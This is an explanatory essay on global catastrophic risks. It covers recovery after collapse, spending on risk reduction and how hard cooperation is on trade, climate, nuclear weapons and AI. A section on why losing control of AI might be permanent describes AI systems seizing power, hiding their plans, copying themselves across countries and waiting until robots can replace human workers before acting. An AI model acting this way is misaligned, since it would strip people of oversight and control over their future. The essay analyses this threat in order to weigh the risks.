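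AI could also help states reach agreements. In Fearon's account, two countries may fight because each is too confident of winning. Forecasts from an AI system that both trusted might bring their expectations closer, though the forecasts could not account for forces that either side kept secret. In a 2024 study of more than 5,000 people in Britain, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI mediator write statements meant to express what a divided group could agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But the participants were members of the public discussing policy, and they had no reason to bluff.

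McAleese argues more broadly that AI could reduce nearly every other risk. The cumulative risk from some dangers, such as nuclear war, grows for as long as the world is exposed to them, while the danger from superintelligence comes mostly when people first create it. If they survive that, a superintelligence that shared their aims could protect them from most other threats, so every year of delay means another year of exposure to those threats.

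McAleese guesses that an extra year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point. By Ord's figures, the risk from everything except AI is about 6.7 per cent over a century, or 0.07 points a year. Waiting a year would therefore reduce the total risk unless McAleese's guess were about 15 times too high. This assumes that the delay itself does not make war more likely, but it might if one country waited while its rival caught up.

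## Whether the world could recover

The total harm from a disaster depends on how long the damage lasts as well as how bad it is at its worst. Over a long enough period, a small permanent loss adds up to more than a huge one from which people recover.

### Temporary and permanent losses

Suppose that, without a disaster, the world would produce 100 units of output every year. In one disaster, output falls by half and then climbs steadily back to 100 over fifty years. The world loses an average of 25 units a year, or 1,250 in all. In another, output falls by 1 per cent and never recovers, so the world loses 1 unit every year for ever. Extinction would end all output, a loss of 100 units every year.

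| How far ahead to count | Half of output, recovering over 50 years | 1% of output for ever | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1,250 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1,250 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1,250 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| For ever, discounted at 2% a year | 920 | 50 | 5,000 |
| For ever, discounted at 0.1% a year | 1,230 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Extinction is the worst outcome in every row, but how much worse depends on the horizon. It is 4 times as bad as the temporary loss over fifty years and 80 times as bad over a thousand. The 1 per cent loss is worse than the temporary loss only over horizons longer than 1,250 years or, for someone who discounts the future, at a discount rate below about 0.08 per cent.

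Hardly any government uses a rate that low, but economic growth offsets part of the discounting, because 1 per cent of a richer world is a bigger loss. In the formula r = δ + ηg from climate economics, growth cancels out exactly if η is 1, leaving only δ, the discount for pure impatience. Someone who counts all generations equally might still use a small δ in case humanity dies out for an unrelated reason. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate the temporary loss and the 1 per cent loss are nearly equal.

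80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be much worse than the death of 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. People who think that nobody is harmed by never being born reject this argument. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify preventing catastrophes without relying on it. For example, cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save, on average, 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If only those people count, extinction is only slightly worse than the death of 99 per cent of them, and it matters much less whether a collapse is permanent.

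### Recovery from slumps and bombing

The notes to *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, list only four falls in world output in the past century: in 1930–32, 1945–46, 2009 and 2020. Another data series shows six since 1960, and each time output passed its old peak within two years.

Individual countries have had much deeper falls in output. American output dropped by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and regained its 1929 level in 1936, though in seven ordinary years it would have grown well beyond that. Western Europe took until the mid-1920s to regain its output of 1913. German and Japanese output fell by half or more at the end of the Second World War, but both had passed their pre-war levels by the mid-1950s.

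The bombing of Japan is a cleaner test, because some cities burned and others escaped. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared the populations of 303 Japanese cities before and after the war. The cities that lost most to the bombing grew fastest afterwards, which they would not have done if the damage had been permanent. The typical city regained its former relative size within about 15 years. Allowing for pre-war growth, bombed cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government rebuilding money explained very little of the recovery.

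Much of the bombed cities' recovery was refugees going home, since the average bombed city lost only about 1 per cent of its people to the bombs. Hiroshima lost at least a fifth of its population at once to the atomic bomb, yet it still returned to its earlier growth path. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, find that the city's layout recovered within five years, but their model also has a stable outcome in which the centre never came back. Rebuilding was therefore something like a stag hunt, worthwhile for each shopkeeper if enough others returned.

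Some damage lasted longer. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that the firebombing of Tokyo left modest inequalities that persisted for decades. More importantly, Davis and Weinstein measured each city's size relative to other Japanese cities, so a nationwide decline would not have shown up. Hiroshima also had undamaged towns nearby, and Japan could still buy food and oil from abroad, whereas no outside help would be available after a worldwide collapse.

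### Plague and the fall of states

The Black Death killed an estimated 23 to 60 per cent of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century. Europe's population took roughly two centuries to recover and England's closer to three, partly because the plague kept returning. But the disease left fields, tools and buildings intact, and most governments survived. European wages more than doubled in the century after the Black Death, probably because there was more land for each worker and landowners had to compete for labour.

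In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. They found 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 86 per cent ended with the population still below its earlier level, often because another downturn followed. Populations that had suffered downturns more often recovered better, so a global economy that has never collapsed may recover less well.

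According to Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. An empire can collapse in this sense while most of its farmers go on farming, free of its taxes. Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, develops this idea in *Goliath's Curse*, a history of collapse told from the point of view of ordinary people. *The People's History of Collapse*, which discusses the book, agrees with Kemp that inequality makes societies fragile.

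The evidence from the western Roman Empire is mixed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), by the historian Bret Devereaux, describes how its cities and urban culture collapsed, while far more survived in the east. The city of Rome had about a million people at its peak and did not reach that number again until the twentieth century. Yet people may have been healthier after the fall. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* shows that people in the west were shortest while Rome dominated the Mediterranean and grew taller as its power collapsed. *People were healthier in the early Middle Ages than in later centuries* (2018) reports on a large study of European skeletons, which found that the middle and lower classes of the early Middle Ages were healthier than their descendants as late as the nineteenth century.

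Britain does not fit the pattern, because the average height of Englishmen rose from 167 to 170 centimetres under Roman rule, according to the University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman’s average height over 2000 years*. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, find that health worsened until the first century AD and then improved, long before the western empire fell. Quade and Gowland, in *Modelling Health during Societal Collapse*, note that researchers studying skeletons have sometimes struggled to link political upheaval to health.

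Even a clear rise in height would not show that a collapse had been good for people. If half the population dies and the rest share the land, the survivors may well eat better, as they did after the Black Death. But the Roman evidence does show that losing a state need not ruin all its people, at least where most of them could grow their own food.

### Whether enough people would survive

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), whose work on nuclear winter the earlier estimates drew on, studied whether a worldwide collapse would lead directly to extinction:

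| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, from a worse war that also used biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thought humanity would probably survive unless the population fell to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people. A population needs roughly 100 to 1,000 people to avoid serious inbreeding. Survivors could live on the food and supplies left in shops and warehouses for one to ten years, depending on their number. In that time they could learn to farm and fish, and many would already know how. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. About 475 million farming households in developing countries work plots of less than two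 hectares, so farming skills are spread over much of the world.

The argument depends heavily on survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that kills every group, such as a decade without harvests anywhere, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation understates the risk if the groups share dangers. The main reason to expect survivors somewhere is that no known disaster would hit the whole world equally. Models of nuclear winter show much milder cooling in Australia and New Zealand than in the north.

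Some evidence counts against this optimism. The 1845 Franklin expedition to the Arctic had over a hundred fit, well-supplied men, and all of them died in a place where the Inuit had lived for centuries. Rodriguez replies that modern survivors would have books, and found that one popular survival guide contained most of the knowledge such explorers had lacked. But survivors might know that a technique exists and still be unable to use it in time. Rodriguez also expected violent fights over food, but spent only an hour or two on that question, so this part of the case is especially tentative.

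### Whether survivors could rebuild industry

Survivors would have books, scrap metal and modern crops, so they would not have to repeat all of history. Rodriguez's 2022 draft on recovery puts the number of libraries in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally at about 700,000. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* give a more cautious figure of at least 230,000. Even the smaller number of libraries would preserve a great deal of knowledge, but books cannot teach every skill. Europeans lost the art of making Roman-style concrete for well over a thousand years, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations can lose skills too. Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools by about 3,500 years ago, after rising seas had cut them off from Australia.

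Estimates of how long recovery would take differ mostly in how much they assume survives. Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* adds up the typical length of past stages: about 2,000 years to settled farming, 2,500 to a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industry, or 5,000 in total. Rodriguez expected surviving knowledge and equipment to speed recovery, and guessed 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Nobody can say much about how long industrialisation would take, because the industrial revolution has happened only once. China seemed close to one in the eleventh century, but its progress later stalled.

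Rodriguez assumed that only natural disasters could wipe people out before civilisation recovered, and on that basis put the chance of eventual recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. With a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a 99.4 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 years. If leftover weapons or other human causes raised the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance would fall to 61 per cent. Rodriguez has since said that parts of the draft are probably wrong, and now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely.

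A common objection to recovery is that people have already burned the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez has good evidence that enough is left for at least one more attempt to rebuild. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Metals may even be easier to get, since survivors could melt down scrap. Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) quotes the writer Lewis Dartnell, who thinks wind and water could replace much of what coal did, but not all of it. The objection becomes stronger if civilisation collapses repeatedly, because each attempt uses up more of what is left, as *Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues.

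Dependence on global supply chains makes a collapse more likely and would probably slow recovery. A modern farm may need fertiliser, fuel and spare parts from several continents. Some experts told Rodriguez that losing half the population would make the whole system collapse, but most thought it would keep working in some regions. People have improvised well in past shortages. Prisoners of war built radios from razor blades and pencils, and many European cars ran on gas made from wood. But nobody has improvised a chip factory, so survivors might recover the technology of 1900 much faster than that of 2026.

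Kemp argues that today's weapons would also make a collapse far more dangerous than earlier ones. When Rome fell, people fought over the remains with swords. Survivors now would inherit thousands of nuclear warheads and perhaps stores of dangerous germs. Many warheads would stop working as designed within decades, because they use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12 years, but survivors could still reuse the plutonium. No past collapse offers evidence on how survivors with such weapons would behave.

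People might also rebuild a worse world. The researcher Haydn Belfield, in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, wrote that a collapse without recovery was unlikely but possible. He thought the more important question was which ethical and political systems would dominate afterwards. MacAskill expects the survivors' culture to be "less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial, and less morally open-minded".

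*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* quotes that prediction and argues that it is too confident. Using a list of 74 civilisations compiled by an AI system, the essay finds that democracy arose independently about four times. This is weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges, but it suggests that democracy could return. The essay also predicts that democracies would survive a nuclear war better than most countries. Its greater concern is that bad values could become permanent if people who held them built powerful AI. The evidence in this debate is firmest on the number of farmers and the remaining coal, while predictions about values are mostly guesswork.

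### Which damage would heal

A breakdown of trade is the easiest of the four to undo. A full tariff war that cut output by 2.8 per cent for fifty years would score 140 on the scale of the first table, about a ninth of the score for the temporary disaster, and governments could end it at any time. The ozone layer recovers on its own once people stop damaging it, though this takes most of a century.

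Warming is much closer to the small permanent loss. If each degree lowers output by 2 to 3 per cent for good, 2.8°C would lower it by roughly 6 to 8 per cent. Over a thousand years, that adds up to far more lost output than the temporary disaster. Adaptation, or removing carbon dioxide from the air, could reduce the loss. Other damage is harder to reverse. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment that warming of 1.5 to 2°C would probably set off six large, self-sustaining changes, including the slow collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

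Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes MacAskill's view that even severe warming is unlikely to cause a worldwide collapse directly. But it could hinder recovery from a collapse caused by something else. MacAskill's best guess is that temperatures would stay roughly constant for ten thousand years after emissions stopped. Farming began only once the climate had become warm and stable. Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is more likely, mainly because extreme heat might prevent farming from starting again.

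The world would probably recover from a nuclear war, but only after a very long time. Even if nuclear winter starved most of humanity, the sky would clear within about a decade. If a quarter of the population survived and numbers then grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to its pre-war size in about 140 years. Industry and government could take much longer to rebuild, and survivors might fight again. Permanent collapse is therefore possible but seems less likely than recovery, though the evidence is too thin to give a precise probability.

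### Why losing control of AI might be permanent

After most disasters, the cause of the damage goes away. In a nuclear war, for example, the explosions end and the soot eventually falls to the ground. The survivors would have an enormous amount to rebuild, but nothing would be trying to stop them. AI systems that had seized power would still be running, and they would have a reason to prevent a human recovery if it threatened their aims.

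AI systems that had taken power might also be harder to remove than any human ruler. Dictators grow old and depend on soldiers and officials who can change sides, whereas software does not age and can run as thousands of copies in different countries. If it also controlled the factories and power stations that kept it running, it would no longer need anyone's cooperation. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups a takeover by misaligned AI with extinction, as an outcome that leaves the future with roughly zero value. The future might have so little value even if people survived, depending on what the AI systems did with their power.

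A takeover might be only partial. An AI system could control one company's data centres while governments still had their armies and other AI systems to help them. People might also notice the danger early, because weaker systems would probably make clumsy attempts before stronger ones succeeded. The incidents of 2026 were a warning of this kind, but some went unnoticed for months, and a system that planned to seize power would try harder to hide.

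People might also reverse a takeover. AI runs on chips that eventually fail, and replacing them still takes mines, power stations and thousands of skilled workers. A system that seized power today could not keep itself going for long without human help. But a capable system would have a reason to wait until robots could do this work. This argument is therefore strongest for the next few years and weakens as companies automate more of the economy.

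These replies would have to succeed nearly every time to make permanence unimportant. Suppose people usually regain control, but lose half of output and take fifty years to rebuild, and sometimes they lose everything for good. Over a thousand years, the permanent cases would account for more than half of the expected loss if they made up just over 1 per cent of all cases. If future losses are discounted at 2 per cent a year, the permanent cases would have to make up about 16 per cent to account for that share.

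If people lost control of AI gradually, they might face no opponent at first, so they could reverse the loss by passing laws and retraining workers. But they might lose the power to insist on these measures. After the Black Death, workers won higher wages because landowners could not manage without them, whereas workers replaced by machines would not have that bargaining power.

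## Which failure of cooperation is easiest to fix

Governments have already largely fixed one of these failures, the thinning of the ozone layer. The table compares the conditions they faced then with those for the remaining problems.

| | Trade | Carbon emissions | Ozone layer | Great-power war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisive parties** | The United States, China and the EU | About ten large emitters | About two dozen companies | The United States, Russia and China | Two governments and fewer than ten companies |
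| **Gain from acting alone** | A gain for small countries, a small loss for large ones | A gain on cheap cuts, a loss on costly ones | Large for the United States, small for poorer countries | Saves money, but may weaken deterrence | A few days' delay from a six-week pause |
| **Checking compliance** | Easy, because exporters notice a tariff at once | Easy for fuel, harder for farms and forests | Fairly easy, though one breach lasted six years | Easy for silos, hard for stored warheads | Fairly easy for big data centres, hard for what they run |
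| **Substitute** | Subsidies, for some industries | Cheap for electricity, costly for cement and aviation | Affordable within about ten years | Conventional weapons, in part | Less capable AI, for many uses |
| **Delay before harm shows** | Months | Decades | Years to decades | No sign until a war starts | Unknown, though small incidents have begun |
| **Penalty for leaving** | Matching tariffs, which most countries did not impose in 2025 | None under the Paris Agreement | Loss of trade in the chemicals | A rival's build-up | No agreement to leave |
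| **Correcting errors** | Months or years | Thousands of years for ice sheets | Most of a century | Years for arsenals, perhaps centuries after a war | Perhaps never |

Trade looks like the easiest of the open problems to fix, because the harm shows quickly and tariffs are easy to check and repeal. Fewer parties are decisive for AI than for carbon emissions, but there is no AI agreement to build on, and a mistake could be permanent. Having few parties also helps less than one might expect, since the leaders of the three main nuclear powers met in Shenzhen in November and agreed to nothing binding.

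### The likeliest success and the best use of effort

People often confuse the problem the world is most likely to solve with the problem where extra effort would do most good. If voters are about to force the repeal of an unpopular tariff, a campaign against it adds little. But a problem that will probably go unsolved can still deserve funding if solving it would do enough good.

Suppose risk A is 10 per cent, and $1 billion of extra effort would cut it by a thousandth of itself, or 0.01 percentage points. Risk B is only 0.1 per cent, and the same money would cut it by a hundredth of itself, or 0.001 points. B is ten times as easy to reduce, but the money does ten times as much good when spent on A. If the people working on A were too optimistic, and $1 billion would cut it by only one part in 20,000, A would fall by 0.0005 points, half as much as B.

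The two uses of the money are equally good if the cut to A is one part in 10,000. Nobody could tell from experience whether a project had cut A by more or less than that, because a world that avoids extinction looks the same whether the chance of extinction was 10 per cent or 9.99 per cent.

Some efforts also backfire. Suppose a safety project has a 60 per cent chance of cutting A by a thousandth and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by helping developers build more capable AI sooner. On average, A falls by only 0.002 points.

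In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines tractability as the level of risk if nobody makes an effort, minus the level after the best effort people could reasonably make. This measures everything effort could achieve, but a donor or minister needs to know how much the next billion spent would reduce the risk, which depends on how much others are already spending.

### What the world spends now

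No single source covers all the threats in the same way. The climate figures below come from the Climate Policy Initiative and the ClimateWorks Foundation, and the nuclear figure from Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The AI figures are totals from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of donors. Many of its entries are best guesses, and it counts some money twice.

| Problem | Spending | What the figure covers |
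|---|---|---|
| Climate | About $1.9 trillion in 2023 | Public and private investment in cutting emissions and adapting |
| Climate | $9–16 billion in 2023 | Donations for cutting emissions |
| AI | $0.55 billion in 2025, and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026 | Donations for AI safety |
| Trade | About $250 million in 2025 | The budget of the World Trade Organization |
| Ozone | About $230 million a year for 2027–29 | The Multilateral Fund |
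| Nuclear weapons | $30–50 million a year in the early 2020s | Donations for nuclear security |

These figures leave out a lot, including the diplomats and weapons inspectors governments pay and the safety researchers AI companies employ. Even so, donors spend very little compared with the people building the dangerous technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 500 times what the bulletin's donors gave for safety. The nuclear powers spent roughly 3,000 times as much on their arsenals that year as donors spent on nuclear security.

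AI safety is becoming less neglected. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million in funding for 2017, which had grown roughly sixtyfold by 2025. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of it each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $3.7 billion a year, twice the 2026 total. Much of the money for checking on AI companies would then depend on the value of those companies' shares.

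The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much is worth spending to reduce the risk from AI. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, reports that some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing. The main version gives more than 8 per cent. For the United States, 1 per cent would be about $300 billion. These results depend on how much risk the money can remove, which is the hardest part to estimate.

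A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of the money spent on a problem does about as much good as the last. Suppose each doubling cuts a risk by 1 per cent of itself. Another $10 million would take donors' nuclear spending from $40 million to $50 million, about a third of a doubling. The same sum would be less than a hundredth of a doubling for AI safety. With Ord's estimates of the risks, the results are:

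| Risk | Size of the risk | Reduction from another $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 10 points | 0.0008 points |
| Nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.0003 points |
| Great-power war, including its effect on other risks | 1.7 points | 0.0055 points |

The best use of the $10 million therefore depends on whether one counts the other risks that war makes worse, and on whether one counts only donors' money as existing spending. If diplomats do much the same work as the people donors pay, spending on war prevention is already in the billions, and another $10 million would do less good there than in AI safety.

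### Trade and climate: remedies that already work

Trade is the strongest candidate for results within a few years. The rules and the negotiators already exist, most countries still follow the rules among themselves, and both sides gain as soon as a tariff falls. Pujolas and Rossbach estimate that the American tariffs cost the world about $504 billion a year. Ending them a month early would save about $42 billion, so a $100 million campaign to do that would be worthwhile even with a 1 in 400 chance of success.

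The obstacle to restoring trade cooperation is that the government with the most power to ignore the rules has to change its mind. The stakes are limited, because the world could recover even from a full tariff war.

The best argument that climate change is the easiest to fix is that cheap clean energy lets progress continue without much agreement. The gains are also hard to reverse, because a new government that leaves a treaty cannot make solar panels expensive again everywhere else. Border charges and climate clubs could add pressure to cut emissions where clean technology still costs more.

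Another $1 billion for ordinary solar farms would increase existing climate spending by about one part in 1,900, and investors might have built them anyway. The money would probably do more good in industries that have no cheap clean alternative yet. If $1 billion of research led to cheap clean cement soon enough to avoid 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the benefit would be $20 billion, valued at $200 a tonne. The research could fail, but it would be worth funding if its chance of success were above 5 per cent.

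### War and AI: few parties and higher stakes

The tools for preventing war already exist and have worked between enemies. Restoring the New START inspections should be easier than inventing an inspection system for a new technology. Success would also reduce several other risks.

But a lack of money seldom stops an arms treaty. Three leaders would have to want one, and China's leader so far does not. Donors can still prepare for a time when all three do. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismologists and their instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This private project showed that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring on its own soil, a year before the INF Treaty required it.

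AI carries the largest estimated risk, fewer than ten companies work at the frontier, and the chips they need come from a few factories. Verified limits would also be easiest to introduce soon, before cheaper training makes small hidden sites dangerous, so a year of work now may be worth several later. Smaller countries can contribute too. Leigh suggests that Australia would have most influence by excelling at one thing, such as cybersecurity or testing AI models.

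The case against calling loss of control over AI the easiest failure to fix is that nobody knows how to turn money into safety reliably. Inspectors cannot yet tell what a data centre's chips are doing, the American government does not want to slow down, and alignment research may fail or speed up the race. But unlike most of the other problems, this one might be avoided without any agreement. If alignment turns out to be easy and cheap, developers could prevent a sudden loss of control on their own, though people might still hand over control gradually.

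On present evidence, trade breakdown is the problem governments are most likely to fix. Extra effort would probably do more good on AI or war, but that judgement depends on rough estimates of risk and even rougher guesses about what the effort would achieve.

### How much harder AI is

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan claims that cooperation on AI is orders of magnitude harder than on climate change or nuclear weapons. If so, extra effort on AI might achieve very little. Dasdan bases this claim on a "Tragedy Index", which scores five conditions: the number of actors, the harm each does to the others, the pressure on each to defect, the loss to everyone if all defect, and the difficulty of enforcing an agreement. Each condition scores 10 if low, 100 if medium, 1,000 if high and 10,000 if extreme. The index is the fifth root of the product of the five scores.

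| | Actors | Harm to others | Pressure to defect | Shared loss | Enforcement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| AI with two scores changed | Low | High | Extreme | Extreme | High | 1,000 |

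The first three rows are Dasdan's. According to them, AI is about four times as hard to fix as the others, which is less than one order of magnitude.

Even the size of that gap depends on the choice of scale. AI's scores are three steps higher in total than those of climate change or nuclear weapons. Each step multiplies a score by ten, a choice that Dasdan calls "somewhat arbitrary". If each step only doubled the score, AI would be 1.5 times as hard as either of the other two. It would be 100 times as hard only if each step multiplied the score by more than 2,000.

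The ranking does not depend much on how the conditions are weighted. AI scores at least as high as climate change on all five, so no set of weights could make climate change rank as harder to fix than AI. Nuclear weapons score higher than AI only on harm to others. If the other four conditions had equal weights, harm to others would need more than half the total weight for nuclear weapons to rank as harder than AI.

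The scores are easier to dispute. Dasdan counts companies, universities, governments and open-source programmers as actors in AI, but only a few companies can train the most capable models. The "extreme" score for enforcement depends on developers being able to hide their training, which is difficult when it takes a data centre that satellites can see. With these two scores changed, as in the last row, AI rates as exactly as hard to fix as the others.

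Dasdan replies to the point about data centres that training keeps getting cheaper, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 built a very capable model with far less computing power than its rivals used. That is a good reason to expect enforcement to get harder, but not to think it is already impossible. Dasdan also notes that the index is for AI at or above human level, and rates the present competition at about 1,000, though the scores given for it work out at 1,585.

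A problem with a high score can still have a simple remedy. Bank runs also score 1,000, yet deposit insurance has stopped most runs by ordinary savers. This required a national government that could guarantee deposits by law.

Dasdan predicts that voluntary pauses in AI development will never start or will quickly collapse. OpenAI and Anthropic started pauses in 2026, but they were too short to test the prediction much. Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Countries already at war have much less to lose by escalating than rivals at peace, so this is weak evidence about whether the United States and China could agree on AI.

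### Whether time will make AI easier

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives another reason to expect cooperation on AI to be unusually hard. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most tasks.) It argues that many problems begin as a prisoner's dilemma and become an assurance game as the damage builds up. Fishing crews who share a bay meet every season, so they can punish anyone who takes too much. They can all see the catch shrinking, and they gain less from cheating as the fish run out.

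AI may lack all three of these advantages. A company or country might need to win only once. A company's rivals mostly cannot see its safety failures. And a lead in AI may grow with use, unlike a fishery, which shrinks. The essay adds that the threat of retaliation helped to stabilise nuclear rivalry, but a country that lost the race to superintelligence might have no way to retaliate.

The older problems did not become easier to fix simply because the harm became visible. Cod catches off Newfoundland shrank for years, but fishing continued until Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had proof of damage, and recent progress on climate owes more to cheap solar panels than to visible harm.

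For now, AI developers also face each other repeatedly. They release new models every few months, and the incidents of 2026 were visible enough to lead to pauses and a Senate hearing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one half. If each new generation of models has a 10 per cent chance of ending the contest, the chance of another round is 90 per cent and cooperation can last. If developers come to think that the next generation has a 60 per cent chance of ending it, cooperation breaks down. A large prize for the winner would make it break down sooner.

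The essay also gives the best reply to its own argument. The prize for winning the race may not exist, because a developer that races is more likely to lose control of what it builds. If every developer understood this, racing alone would no longer be the best outcome for any of them, and the race would become an assurance game. In a fishery this change comes from the shrinking catch, but in AI it would have to come from evidence and persuasion. Research that shows clearly how powerful models fail could therefore make cooperation easier, even if it does not make any model safer.

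### Has humanity been careful or lucky?

What people expect from all these problems depends partly on how well they think humanity has cooperated so far. Buck's essay on the nuclear record is mostly a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, who speaks for Buck. The optimist asks how many nuclear weapons the pessimist would have bet, in 1945, would be used in war over the next fifty years. None were, and the pessimist admits that they would have lost. But the pessimist would have won other bets, such as one that someone would build a "dead hand", a system for launching missiles after a country's leaders had been killed.

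The optimist thinks people remember the worst failures and that governments would do better when the stakes were very high. The pessimist sees no sign of this, since governments have handled nuclear weapons no better than smaller problems. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who mostly took the optimist's side in the comments, suggested that something must be preventing the worst failures, even if nobody knows what it is.

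Others replied that nobody would be alive to discuss a disaster that killed everyone. An example from the comments shows how much this could matter. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be careful or careless with nuclear weapons, with these results:

| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Careless | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Everyone has survived so far, which by the ordinary calculation raises the chance that humanity is careful from 50 per cent to 70/(70 + 10), or 87.5 per cent. But some philosophers think that people should not treat their own survival as evidence, because they could not have observed anything else. These philosophers would consider only the share of survivors who live in a world that escaped disaster, which is 99 per cent if humanity is careful and 91 per cent if it is careless. Because those figures are so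 close, the chance that humanity is careful rises only to 52 per cent.

Shah answered that most past dangers would have left many people alive. Suppose instead that the worst outcome is a war that kills half of humanity, and that the chance of this war is 30 per cent if people are careful and 90 per cent if they are careless. The philosophers' method then gives an 82 per cent chance that humanity is careful. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore some evidence that people are careful, though the near misses suggest that luck helped. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because until recently no system was capable enough for people to lose control of it.

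### Better institutions or a world authority

It might be better to improve cooperation in general than to choose between threats. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare this to giving a tightrope walker a balancing pole, which helps against any gust of wind. They think the prisoner's dilemma is too narrow a model, because groups also fail when they cannot combine what their members know. In the research they review, a group's success depends more on how its members interact than on how clever they are individually. Forecasting tournaments that combine many people's estimates tend to beat individual experts.

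Better shared judgement would have helped in 1931, when governments could not agree on what was wrong with the world economy. It would help less when everyone understands the problem but still gains by cheating. Most of the experiments also involved small groups with a common goal, and rival governments often lack one.

Assadi considers more drastic remedies for what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers but were able to take the land because there were more of them. Assadi sees three ways to avoid another such outcome: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or technology that makes defence so much easier than attack that a society can ignore its rivals.

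A world government could end an arms race by law, but it could also become a permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a worldwide dictatorship would have no foreign rivals to fall behind, and its people would have no freer country to compare it with. Many East Germans could make that comparison by watching West German television.

Suppose a world government would reduce all other existential risk from 17 per cent to 7 per cent, but had a 15 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total risk would then be 1 − 0.93 × 0.85, or about 21 per cent, which is higher than the original 17 per cent. A world government would reduce the total risk only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were below about 11 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that in advance.

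Assadi thinks cooperation between states may be more promising. He describes one proposal in which countries hand over a large deposit when they sign a treaty and lose it if they break their promises. In the earlier climate treaty with ten members, a country that left would gain $12.6 billion a year, so a deposit of about $126 billion would be needed to cancel ten years of gains. Few governments would hand over that much, but smaller deposits might work for narrower agreements in which cheating pays less.

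Rivals could also build machines together that check or enforce a treaty automatically. Assadi warns of the risk by citing a 2015 programming contest, where entrants had to write nuclear inspection software that appeared to work correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

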